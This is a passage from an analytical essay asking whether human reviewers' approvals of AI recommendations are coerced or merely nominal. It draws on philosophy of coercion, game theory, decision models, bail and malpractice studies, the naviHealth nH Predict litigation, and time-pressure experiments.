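If only threats coerce, an employer could avoid coercing anyone by announcing its penalties at the interview. An insurer, for example, could say that it never threatened anybody, because it offered a job with a 95% rule to people who had no job and were free to turn it down.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, thought that offers can also be coercive. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. He did not cause the illness or her poverty, and she is better off with the offer than without it. Feinberg still calls it coercive because her only alternative is unacceptable. A job applicant who would otherwise go hungry is in a similar position. On this view, it makes no difference whether the insurer has a right to set the rate.

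Feinberg measures the pressure by how bad the consequence seems to the person facing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone terrified of being patted on the back would then count as coerced by a threat to do it. An enormous bonus could also coerce if it put enough pressure on a person. An objective standard like Olsaretti's rules out both results.

Zimmerman's view of offers is narrower. He begins with a condition on all coercion, which is that complying must be much better for the person than refusing. In symbols, coercion requires that

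u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

where u is how good an outcome is for the person, A is doing what the coercer demands, T is suffering the threatened consequence, and n is some threshold. For the reviewer, A is approving the seven cases and T is dismissal. Zimmerman doesn't think that anyone can say exactly where the threshold lies. He is unsure, for example, about a person who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer, since the victim saves only a dollar by paying.

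Zimmerman then asks how the person came to be in such a weak position. In his example, an island has two factories, both of which offer terrible jobs. The owner of one factory kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and the next day offers him a job that will keep him from starving. The owner of the other factory had nothing to do with the kidnapping but finds the man first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman holds that both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

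From this he derives two conditions for a coercive job offer. There must be a feasible alternative that the worker would strongly prefer, and the employer must be actively preventing the worker from having it. An insurer would meet both conditions if it got every other insurer in the region to agree not to hire its reviewers, and then told those reviewers to approve 95% or leave. If other jobs were scarce for reasons unrelated to the insurer, the same terms might be exploitative but would not be coercive.

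The encyclopedia suggests that the dispute about coercive offers may be more about wording than substance. In the island case, the kidnapping coerces the man, and we could say so without calling the job offer coercive. For approvals, an employer's conduct outside the workplace can matter as much as what it tells reviewers. An agreement between firms not to hire each other's staff makes dismissal much worse, even if neither firm's disciplinary policy mentions it.

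### Anderson on power and necessity

In *Coercion in Employment*, Scott Anderson (2012) examines what the coercer can do and chooses to do, rather than starting from a baseline. On his account, a coercer has far more power than the other person and intentionally uses it, for purposes of his own choosing, to limit what that person can do. The coercer may use threats or more direct means, such as locking people in.

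The same threat can coerce one employee and not another, depending on how much power the employer has over each. Anderson imagines a computer programmer with plenty of job offers nearby, whose boss threatens to fire her for taking unscheduled breaks. The threat hardly matters, because the boss can't stop her from earning a good living elsewhere. Most employees have less choice, and many also need a reference from the employer they would be leaving. The boss doesn't have to state the threat, because staff who have seen colleagues fired for displeasing management can work out what to avoid. An insurer could therefore do without a written quota. If it dismissed a few reviewers who refused often, the rest would probably understand that frequent refusals put their jobs at risk.

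This account would make almost every instruction at work coercive. Anderson avoids that result by setting aside demands that an employer must make to stay in business. A firm that pays people who never turn up will fail, so the demand to turn up comes from the market and not from the employer's own will. A demand for sex serves no productive purpose, so this exception doesn't cover it. His harder example is an employer who requires permission for bathroom breaks. Comparing the firm with similar ones may show whether the rule is necessary, though it won't always give an answer. If the firm is comfortably profitable, Anderson thinks there are good grounds to say that it chose the rule and is coercing its staff.

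Anderson therefore asks whether the insurer had to set the rate, while Wertheimer would ask whether it had the right to. A target for the number of cases reviewed could pass Anderson's test fairly easily, because reviewers cost money and the insurer has to process claims promptly. An approval quota is harder to defend, because it dictates how often reviewers approve the AI's decisions as well as how fast they work. The insurer might say that refusals take longer to process, but if the delay comes from a long form, it could shorten the form.

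Treating customers' needs as the measure of necessity is problematic in health insurance, where the customers are often companies that want cheap cover for their employees. Quotas that deter reviewers from refusing to approve an AI system's denials might suit these companies. Anderson's test could then excuse a demand because it was profitable, even though it harmed patients' health. Anderson concedes that whether the employer or the market imposed a rule may make little difference to the employee. The distinction helps to identify who is responsible, but not whether the reviewer could have refused.

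His earlier *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008) gives a good argument that coercion need not involve a wrong. A police officer who tells a robber to drop the gun or be shot uses much the same technique as the robber, but for a legitimate purpose. We need a word for what they have in common, partly to explain why the state may stop private groups from using the technique even for good ends. The article also counts a threat as coercion even when the person would have complied anyway. The criminal law constrains people who have no wish to steal, and by the same reasoning the insurer coerces reviewers in the weeks when only three recommendations look wrong. This is a reasonable way to describe the insurer's conduct but would be a poor way to sort approvals, because it would group those weeks with the week of the faulty update.

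Kiener reports that some philosophers doubt that one concept of coercion serves all these purposes. For example, a threat to break someone's window may be wrongful interference without excusing a victim who commits murder to prevent it. To sort approvals, it seems best to ask whether pressure from someone decided the outcome, and to consider the employer's rights only when asking separately whether the employer did wrong. Whether or not the employer did wrong, the seven approvals fail as a check on the AI system. The clerk who enters the doctors' decisions is not a counterexample, because nobody was asking for the clerk's judgment.

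### When the approval goes to someone else

Workplace approvals often involve a third party who made no threat, unlike a robbery, where the person who makes the threat also gets the money. An insurer might press its reviewers to approve recommendations from a vendor that collects a fee for each one accepted. An accountancy firm might tell a junior accountant to approve AI-prepared tax returns at the expected rate, and each approval would commit a client to the figures. The vendor and the client may not know that anyone was threatened.

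Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that a serious and illegitimate threat invalidates consent whoever makes it. In one case, a man threatens to beat a woman up unless she gives $500 to somebody else, who keeps the money in his mattress. Once she has escaped the threat, she asks for it back. It seems clear that he should return it. Millum's explanation is that she never really decided to give it, because the man who threatened her made the decision for her when it wasn't his to make.

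But Millum also thinks that the recipient may act on invalid consent if doing so is a reasonable joint decision for the two parties. If someone threatens to beat the woman unless she gets a tattoo, and a tattooist has no other way to protect her, he does nothing wrong by tattooing her at her request, even though her consent is still invalid.

Kiener (2020), in *Consent and Living Organ Donation*, draws a different conclusion from a medical case. James could donate part of his lungs to his sick daughter but doesn't want to. His wife Debby threatens to divorce him and dismiss him from the family company, which would leave him homeless. Kiener describes two ways the hospital might respond:

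- In the case he calls Respect, the surgeon meets the family and tries to stop the pressure, but fails. James then asks the surgeon to go ahead and to stop interfering.
- In No Help, hospital policy would let the surgeon tell the family that James is not a compatible donor, without giving the reason. This would end the pressure. The surgeon declines to do it, and James consents.

Debby makes the same threat in Respect and No Help, but Kiener thinks that the surgeon may operate only in Respect. He says everyone in the organ donation debate accepts that surgery is permissible only if the donor's consent is voluntary. It follows that James consents voluntarily in Respect. Kiener concludes that voluntariness depends on control by the people who receive the consent, and not directly on outside pressure.

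Millum's tattoo case gives a reason to reject the premise. If a recipient may sometimes act on consent that a threat has invalidated, the surgeon's permission to operate doesn't show that James consented voluntarily. It may show only that James had nothing better available. Kiener's view also implies that the seven approvals might count as voluntary if the vendor had learned about the quota and asked the insurer to drop it without success. That would be strange, because the reviewer would have faced the same threat of dismissal and approved for the same reason. It is simpler to say that the insurer coerced the approvals and that the vendor isn't to blame.

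Kiener is right, though, that a recipient can become part of the pressure. A vendor might give managers a screen that ranks reviewers by how often they refuse. If the vendor knows how managers use the ranking and could easily leave it out, its position is closer to that of the surgeon in No Help. The vendor owes the reviewer less than a surgeon owes a patient, but it can no longer claim to play no part in the pressure.

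Philosophers still dispute whether consent in such cases is valid. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that it can be valid if the recipient offers every option that the recipient has a duty to offer, and none that would wrongly reduce the person's autonomy. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, deny that it can be fully valid. In an example from Enoch (2024), *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, someone who hires a bodyguard because of a threat still owes the bodyguard the fee, which at least shows that a background threat isn't enough to invalidate an agreement. Similarly, a reviewer who hires an employment lawyer because of the insurer's quota still has to pay the lawyer.

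These arguments mostly concern people deciding about their own bodies or money. A reviewer decides on behalf of an organisation, which normally has some authority over the decision. On Millum's account, this matters because pressure leaves consent valid if the person applying it has the authority to control the decision. An insurer has considerable authority over how it spends its own money, but an accountancy firm has much less over what its staff certify to clients. The client wanted an accountant's opinion of the tax return, and an approval that a manager extracts by threats is not one.

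### Two firms that would both prefer careful review

Competition can push firms in the same direction without any threat. For example, two rival insurers might each decide whether to keep careful human review of AI recommendations. The invented figures below are annual profits in millions of pounds, with the first firm's profit given first.

| | Second firm keeps careful review | Second firm drops it |
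|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps careful review** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **First firm drops it** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A firm that drops careful review while its rival keeps it saves money, cuts its prices and takes customers from the rival. If both drop it, neither gains customers. They pass most of the savings on in lower prices and both pay for the uncaught errors, so they end up with less than if both had kept careful review.

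If the second firm keeps careful review, the first earns 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. If the second firm drops it, the first earns 3 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. Dropping it earns the first firm 2 more either way, and the same is true for the second firm. Both therefore drop careful review and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

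The result depends on the figures. If customers could see which insurer reviewed its cases carefully, and were willing to pay for it, a firm that stopped doing so might lose business. But both firms would record their cases as "approved", so customers may find it hard to tell the firms apart.

The two firms could promise each other to keep careful review, but each would still earn more by breaking the promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes saw this problem in contracts generally, because whoever performs first cannot be sure the other will follow unless both fear some power that can punish a breach. Suppose a regulator fines any insurer £3 million a year for dropping careful review. Dropping it then earns a firm £5 million instead of £8 million if its rival keeps it, and nothing instead of £3 million if its rival drops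 it too. Keeping it still earns £6 million or £1 million respectively, so both firms keep it. A penalty is coercive on Anderson's account, but this one gets both firms the result they wanted.

### Whether competition forces a firm's hand

A manager who drops careful review in these circumstances will probably say that the market forced the firm to do it. G. A. Cohen's work on workers under capitalism offers some support for this claim. According to *Are Workers Forced to Work?* (Ehring, 2020), Cohen thought the claim that workers are forced to sell their labour was ambiguous, because it may be false of each worker individually but true of workers as a group. He compared them to prisoners in a locked room that any one of them can leave, provided that nobody else does.

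A market could work the same way. There might be enough demanding customers to support one insurer that reviews every case carefully and charges more for it. Any insurer could become that one, so it would be wrong to say that any particular insurer had no choice. But they couldn't all do it, and most claims would go through firms that had cut their review. The two-firm game is a little different, because both firms could keep careful review if they acted together, though neither can bring this about alone.

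The argument against calling competitive pressure coercion is that nobody is doing the coercing. According to Kiener, almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or a group, not just circumstances. Anderson's 2008 article explains that this matters because a coercer picks a target, looks for its weaknesses, and can raise the demand once the target gives in. A rival that cuts its own costs does none of this, and may not care what its competitors do. It would be different if the rival sold below cost to drive out every insurer that still employed reviewers.

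The firm also has alternatives. In the table, an insurer that keeps careful review while its rival drops it still makes £1 million, so the only pressure on it to drop the review is the wish to make £3 million. If it lost £1 million instead, the claim of coercion would be stronger, because the firm would eventually have to close. Even then, its owners might be fairly comfortable. Anderson notes that wealthy owners can sell or rent out their capital and, unlike many employees who lose a job, don't risk losing the basic goods of life. A doctor who owns a small practice and lives on its income has a better claim to lack an acceptable alternative than the shareholders of a large insurer.

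Zimmerman's discussion of competitive markets complicates the reviewer's case. Suppose every insurer has a 95% rule. Without one insurer's rule, its reviewers would hardly be better off, since they would face the same rule anywhere else they could work. By this comparison, no single insurer coerces anyone. But reviewers might be much better off if no insurer had the rule, and Zimmerman sees no reason not to use this wider comparison where we know enough to make it. His other condition still requires that the employers be preventing the better arrangement. He thinks this usually takes some collective activity, such as lobbying against safety regulations.

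On the figures in the table, both firms gain from a rule that binds them equally, so a firm that wanted to keep careful review would have reason to support one. Insurers that lobby together against such a rule help maintain the competitive pressure they complain of. Their opposition isn't conclusive, since a firm could think a particular rule was badly designed, but it greatly weakens their claim to be victims of competition.

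Competition may explain why a manager threatens a reviewer, but the manager is still making a threat and could withdraw it. The seven approvals are therefore coerced if dismissal would leave the reviewer without an acceptable alternative, even if nobody coerced the insurer. Suppose instead that an agency pays freelance reviewers per case and gives most of the work to whoever is fastest, and one of them starts approving doubtful recommendations to keep up. If the agency neither knows nor cares how often anyone refuses, and the reviewer would lose their livelihood by slowing down, the approvals may be non-voluntary without being coerced. Because there is no threat to withdraw, the remedy would have to be a change in how the agency pays for and assigns work.

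## How do penalties for refusing change what reviewers approve?

Most penalties for refusing are milder than the insurer's quota, which made its reviewer approve seven recommendations for fear of dismissal. More often, refusing means losing a quarter of an hour or sitting through an awkward meeting. Such small penalties probably won't stop anyone from refusing a recommendation that is plainly wrong, but they can lead a reviewer to approve one they only suspect is wrong.

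### The refusal threshold

In a simple model, an approver thinks the AI system is wrong about a case with probability *p*. Approving a wrong recommendation gives the approver a loss of *a*, refusing a right one gives a loss of *b*, and any refusal adds a loss of *c*, whether or not the recommendation is right. These losses include harm to a patient or claimant only as far as the approver cares about it or has to answer for it.

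The expected cost of approving is p × a. The expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × b + c. Refusing is therefore cheaper only if

p > (b + c) / (a + b)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold, which is how sure the approver must be that the AI is wrong before refusing pays.

| Situation | a | b | c | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost of refusing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refusing has a cost | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.8 |
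| Following the AI shields the approver | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Both | 4 | 10 | 6 | 1.14 |

In the first situation, the approver refuses whenever the AI seems more likely to be wrong than right. In the second, the same person approves recommendations they think are 70% likely to be wrong.

In the last situation, the threshold is above 1, so no probability can reach it. An approver who is certain that the AI is wrong would still face a penalty of 4 for approving and 6 for refusing, so no evidence would lead them to refuse. This happens whenever c is larger than a. A deployer can therefore end refusals with a fairly mild penalty, as long as it never holds anyone to account for approving a mistake. The approver also has little reason to open the file, because nothing in it would change what they do.

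A quota works slightly differently, because c depends on how often the approver has already refused. The insurer's reviewer can refuse five recommendations a week without penalty, but loses the job after a sixth. The sensible response is to save the five refusals for the clearest mistakes and approve the cases that are only doubtful.

### When the recommendation changes what people want

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) assume that an algorithm's advice changes what people prefer as well as what they believe, because going against the advice carries a penalty of its own. Most research treats the advice only as information that changes beliefs.

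In their main example, an algorithm advises a judge to jail or release a defendant. The judge knows things that the algorithm doesn't, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. The judge and the algorithm's designer agree about how bad it is to jail someone harmless and to release someone who then commits a crime or misses court. But the judge suffers an extra loss if a release goes wrong after the algorithm recommended jail. The judge then releases the defendant only if

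risk ≤ J / (J + R + D)

where J is the cost of jailing someone harmless, R is the cost of a release that goes wrong, and D is the extra loss for having ignored the advice. The risk is the judge's own estimate after hearing the recommendation. If J and R are both 10 and D is zero, the judge releases defendants with a risk of up to 50%. If D is also 10, the limit falls to 33%, and a defendant with a 40% risk goes to jail.

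The extra loss may come from audits, lawsuits, public anger or loss aversion, which is the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. Suppose a judge compares every outcome with what following the advice would have brought, and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this judge behaves as if D were equal to R, even if nobody penalises departures from the advice. Staff may therefore remain somewhat reluctant to refuse even after a deployer abolishes its penalties.

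In the model, judges follow the advice more often as D rises. Their decisions get worse by the standard they share with the designer, because they stop acting on what only they know. The damage tends to be greatest in uncertain cases. D has no effect on a judge who is sure of the outcome, because that judge isn't afraid of being wrong. If D is large and the algorithm knows much less than the judge, giving advice can be worse than giving none.

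In an extension, McLaughlin and Spiess replace D with a flat cost for any departure from the advice, whether or not the departure turns out badly. This gives the same threshold as the simple model above. People may then follow advice they know is wrong, which a penalty only for mistaken refusals would not make them do.

McLaughlin and Spiess advise designers to reduce how often the algorithm gives advice that people are afraid to override, for example by recommending jail only at a higher level of risk. They also suggest letting the algorithm answer "don't know" in the middle range of risk, which frees people to use their own judgment there. If that answer carries no extra loss, some version of the system will always do at least as well as the person or the algorithm alone. Where the algorithm shows a risk score instead of a recommendation, they suggest hiding scores in the middle range.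 If people had nothing to fear from disagreeing, hiding those scores would just waste information.

This advice is useful to a designer who can't change how courts or managers treat disagreement. But it requires a good estimate of how much people fear disagreeing, and the result about giving less often the advice people are afraid to reject is proved only for small extra losses. A deployer that sets the penalty itself has the simpler option of reducing it.

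### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The effect of a recommendation is usually hard to measure because it arrives together with the prediction behind it, but Kentucky introduced the two separately. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout this period, court officers scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested from 0 to 24, and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

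Albright compared the change in release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk cases with the change for high-risk cases, and found an increase of 15 percentage points from 31%. A second comparison used cases just on either side of the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation and a score of 14 did not. After subtracting the gap that existed before the law, Albright found that the recommendation added 6.2 percentage points to a base of 16%.

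The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for cases near the cut-off.

Overriding the recommendation took almost no effort, since a judge only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". In the simple model, *c* was close to zero, so it probably didn't cause the effect. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation lowered *a*. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release.

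The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the court data don't record why judges decided as they did. Some judges may have taken the recommendation as what the legislature wanted and thought it right to comply. Many judges also felt able to disagree, since money bail remained common in cases where the law recommended against it.

A more sceptical brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms built around risk assessment had little or no effect on incarceration rates in Kentucky and Virginia, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding, which concerns the first bail decision and not how many people end up in jail. But the variation among judges suggests that the pressure to follow a recommendation depends heavily on who receives it.

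### Legal liability for disagreeing

Much of the penalty doctors face for disagreeing with an AI system may come from the courts. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether an AI system had also examined the scan, what it found, and whether jurors learned its error rate.

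In the brain bleed case, jurors judged the same mistake by the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient in that version, compared with half when the AI had missed the bleed too and 56% when the description mentioned no AI.

This raises b, the cost of refusing a recommendation that turns out to be right. A higher b gives radiologists a reason to accept every flag, especially since patients seldom sue over an unnecessary follow-up scan. The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because a warning is grounds to look again. But a disagreement leads to a lawsuit only when the radiologist was wrong, so jurors never see the many times a radiologist correctly dismissed a false alarm.

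When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. In a follow-up reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault after one reading of the scan, compared with 53% after two. Hospitals could therefore lower the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI by asking for a second reading, though this would take more time.

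The effect extends beyond American juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. The final sample was 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, after the doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about the dose. They then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

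All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting got similar ratings. But a doctor who rejects the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the effect of disagreeing with the AI is clearer when comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Americans rated the nonstandard dose 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. For the standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03. Disagreeing with the AI lowered ratings by about 0.4 points in both cases. The German doctors' ratings differed significantly only for the nonstandard dose, and the German public's only for the standard one.

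People who read a short description haven't heard witnesses or argued with other jurors, and neither experiment tested whether doctors change their decisions in response. But doctors can be cautious without knowing the exact figures. Albright quotes a therapist who worried about overriding an algorithm: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk".

### naviHealth and nH Predict

The best-documented allegation of penalties for refusing concerns naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict model. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company for the health news site STAT, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of 6 million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need nursing home care.

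One of those patients was Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer had hired naviHealth to manage such care. The model predicted she could leave after 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified for coverage, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars.

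According to *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the series, STAT also reported the 1% target and the threat of dismissal that the lawsuit alleges. The target was an overall one, but suppose the company applied it to one employee with 50 patients whose projected stays averaged 17 days. The projections would add up to 850 days, so the employee could exceed them by 8.5 days. One patient who needed another week would use up seven of those days, so, as with any quota, the employee could disagree once but not often.

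naviHealth disputes this account, telling STAT that it uses the tool only as a guide to inform families and care providers about the help a patient may need. A spokesperson for its parent company, Optum, said the lawsuit over the model "has no merit", as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The remaining claims in the lawsuit are largely about whether people made the decisions. The judge dismissed several claims but let two contract claims continue, because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents that include records of the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations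 about such care. These go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth says it began using the model, so they may show whether the treatment of staff changed. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, though that doesn't show that pressure on staff caused the rise.

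No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. On 1 September 2026, a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that the parties had not yet argued whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members.

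### Costs on one side only

A much milder penalty than this can still favour acceptance. The Home Office's IPIC tool reportedly requires staff to write down their reasons when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Writing a reason is a small burden in a single case, but staff who are unsure and have many cases to get through would have some incentive to accept, even if the Home Office sets no targets, as it says.

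Hospital prescribing software shows the opposite imbalance. It may warn a doctor of an allergy or a dangerous drug combination, but clinicians dismiss most of these alerts. Dismissing one often takes only a click or two, whereas acting on it may mean finding another drug, changing the order and perhaps phoning a colleague.

We can add this to the model by letting d stand for the effort of accepting. Refusing then pays if

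p > (b + c − d) / (a + b)

With a and b at 10, c at zero and d at 6, the threshold falls to 0.2, so a doctor would dismiss an alert that they thought was 70% likely to be right. Effort doesn't fully explain the high dismissal rate, because many alerts warn of problems that don't matter for the particular patient, and dismissing those is good practice. But the example shows that people don't simply defer to software and are also influenced by which response is less trouble.

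If accepting and refusing take the same effort, c and d cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.5. The Home Office could do this by asking for equally brief reasons for both, or no reasons for either.

### Whether a cost of refusing can be justified

A deployer might reply, with some support, that refusing should carry a penalty because people override good advice carelessly. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm deciding bail by itself could reduce the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. McLaughlin and Spiess also accept that pressure to follow advice may improve decisions if the decision-maker's priorities differ from the designer's. For example, a judge who cares too little about needless detention might do better by following a recommendation to release.

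Refusals may also use other people's time. If a specialist spends 15 minutes on each refused case, the approver can reasonably take that into account.

But a penalty for refusing deters refusals that the reviewer is unsure about, and many of those may be correct. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 recommendations and thinks that 70 are each 10% likely to be wrong, 20 are 60% likely and 10 are 90% likely. With no penalty, the reviewer refuses recommendations whose probability of being wrong is above a threshold of 0.5, which covers the last two groups. A penalty of 6 raises the threshold to 0.8, so the reviewer refuses only the last group. The table shows the expected results if the reviewer's estimates are correct, and if only 30% of the middle group is actually wrong.

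| Reviewer's judgment | Cost of refusing | Wrong recommendations approved | Right recommendations refused | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Accurate | 6 | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Too suspicious | 0 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Too suspicious | 6 | 13 | 1 | 14 |

The penalty almost eliminates unnecessary refusals in both cases, but it reduces total mistakes only if the reviewer is too suspicious. A deployer that counts unnecessary refusals but never checks approvals would conclude that the penalty was working in both cases.

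So the deployer needs evidence that its reviewers refuse too much. A low rate of agreement with the AI isn't enough, because the AI may be making the mistakes. Even with that evidence, the form of the penalty matters. Having to write a short reason makes the reviewer think again and can help the deployer find faults in the system. A threat of dismissal does neither particularly well, and it also raises the question of coercion. If the penalty is larger than anything the reviewer would suffer for approving a mistake, reviewers stop making careful refusals as well as careless ones, and the accurate reviewer would approve all 28 wrong recommendations.

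## What happens to approval under deadlines and heavy workloads?

When a reviewer has a full queue and fixed hours, each refusal takes time that other cases need, even if nobody minds how often the reviewer refuses. Having too little time to refuse can make approvals coerced. A heavy workload can also leave too little time to judge a recommendation, and someone who has approved hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them, with or without a deadline. In both cases, the approvals tend to be nominal.

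### Too little time to refuse

Properly reviewing 120 recommendations, at two minutes each, takes the benefits officer 240 of the day's 420 minutes. Each refusal requires a written reason that takes 15 minutes, so the remaining 180 minutes allow only 12 refusals. If 18 recommendations are wrong, even an officer who spots them all must approve at least six to finish the queue. A less able officer would approve more of them, because each correct recommendation refused by mistake uses up one of the 12 refusals.

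Suppose the wrong recommendations come at regular intervals and the officer refuses each one as it comes up. The twelfth refusal comes at about the 80th claim, after 340 minutes. The remaining 80 minutes are just enough to review the other 40 claims and accept them all. A claimant's chance of having an error corrected would therefore depend on their place in the queue. An officer who expected this might ration refusals, as the insurer's reviewer does under a quota.

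The officer thinks the six recommendations are wrong and approves them anyway, so these approvals reflect a decision. Whether they were coerced depends on what happens to an officer who leaves claims unfinished. If the agency dismisses such officers, and this one can't afford to lose the job, the approvals are coerced, even if no manager has mentioned refusals. If a colleague could finish the claims the next morning and the officer would face no trouble for leaving them, the officer had an acceptable alternative and the approvals are voluntary.

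The approvals could also be approvals in name only. Suppose the software puts every unanswered recommendation into effect when the shift ends. An officer with five minutes left doesn't have time to complete a refusal, so the remaining recommendations will take effect whatever the officer thinks of them.

The agency may not have meant to make officers approve mistakes, but it can do the same arithmetic. If 15% of recommendations are wrong, a claim takes 4.25 minutes on average, with two minutes to review each one and another 15 for each refusal. One officer can properly handle about 98 claims a day at that rate, so the agency could reduce the queue to that number. Or it could keep the queue at 120 and accept a reason that takes five minutes to write. All 18 refusals would then take 90 minutes, and the officer would finish with 90 minutes to spare.

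### Too little time to judge

The officer could also make time for refusals by reviewing faster. Suppose the officer notices every wrong recommendation when spending two minutes on each, but only half of them when spending one minute.

| Minutes of review per claim | Refusals there is time for | Wrong recommendations noticed | Noticed but approved | Approved unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
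| 2 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

An officer who spends one minute on each claim never has to approve a recommendation they know is wrong. This may be more comfortable for the officer, but it lets nine errors through instead of six. The problem is also harder for outsiders to notice, because the officer would truthfully say they had time to refuse every recommendation that looked wrong.

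The one-minute approvals are badly informed, but the officer still stops half the errors, so the approvals aren't nominal. They become nominal when the review is too short to affect the outcome, as in the bottom row.

Laboratory studies suggest that people rely more on an AI system when they are short of time, though not always. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked participants to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In one experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with an on-screen clock showing a suggested time of 60 seconds per patient.

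When the recommendation appeared alongside the puzzle, people without the clock followed wrong or second-best advice 41% of the time, compared with 59% for people with the clock. The average time per puzzle was 76 seconds without the clock and 41 seconds with it. Participants who ran past the 60-second limit could continue. In a smaller experiment, where the same people worked both with and without the clock, the clock did not significantly increase how often they followed wrong or second-best advice.

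Time pressure barely lowered the average score of people who had AI advice, which fell from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1. The average for people without advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Relying on the AI was probably a sensible way to cope, because its advice was usually good. But people under time pressure were worse at catching the AI's errors, so a good average is not enough for a deployer that adds a reviewer to catch them.

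Two other experiments support this. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) covers 560 assessments of tissue samples, half of them made under time pressure. Average agreement with the AI, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The difference is small, and agreeing more isn't a mistake when the advice is right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that people under time pressure relied more on the AI and got worse at judging when to rely on it. Participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer on the advice, but overall they didn't use the advice any better.

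The effect of a deadline also depends on whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, and giving them less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on the AI less. People in a hurry probably choose whatever takes least work, which is keeping their own answer if they have already given one and accepting the recommendation if they saw it first. Most approval steps show the recommendation first, so deadlines will tend to favour acceptance. A deployer could ask for the reviewer's view before showing the AI's, but this takes longer. Under time pressure, participants who answered first needed 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41.

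### Claim denials at Cigna

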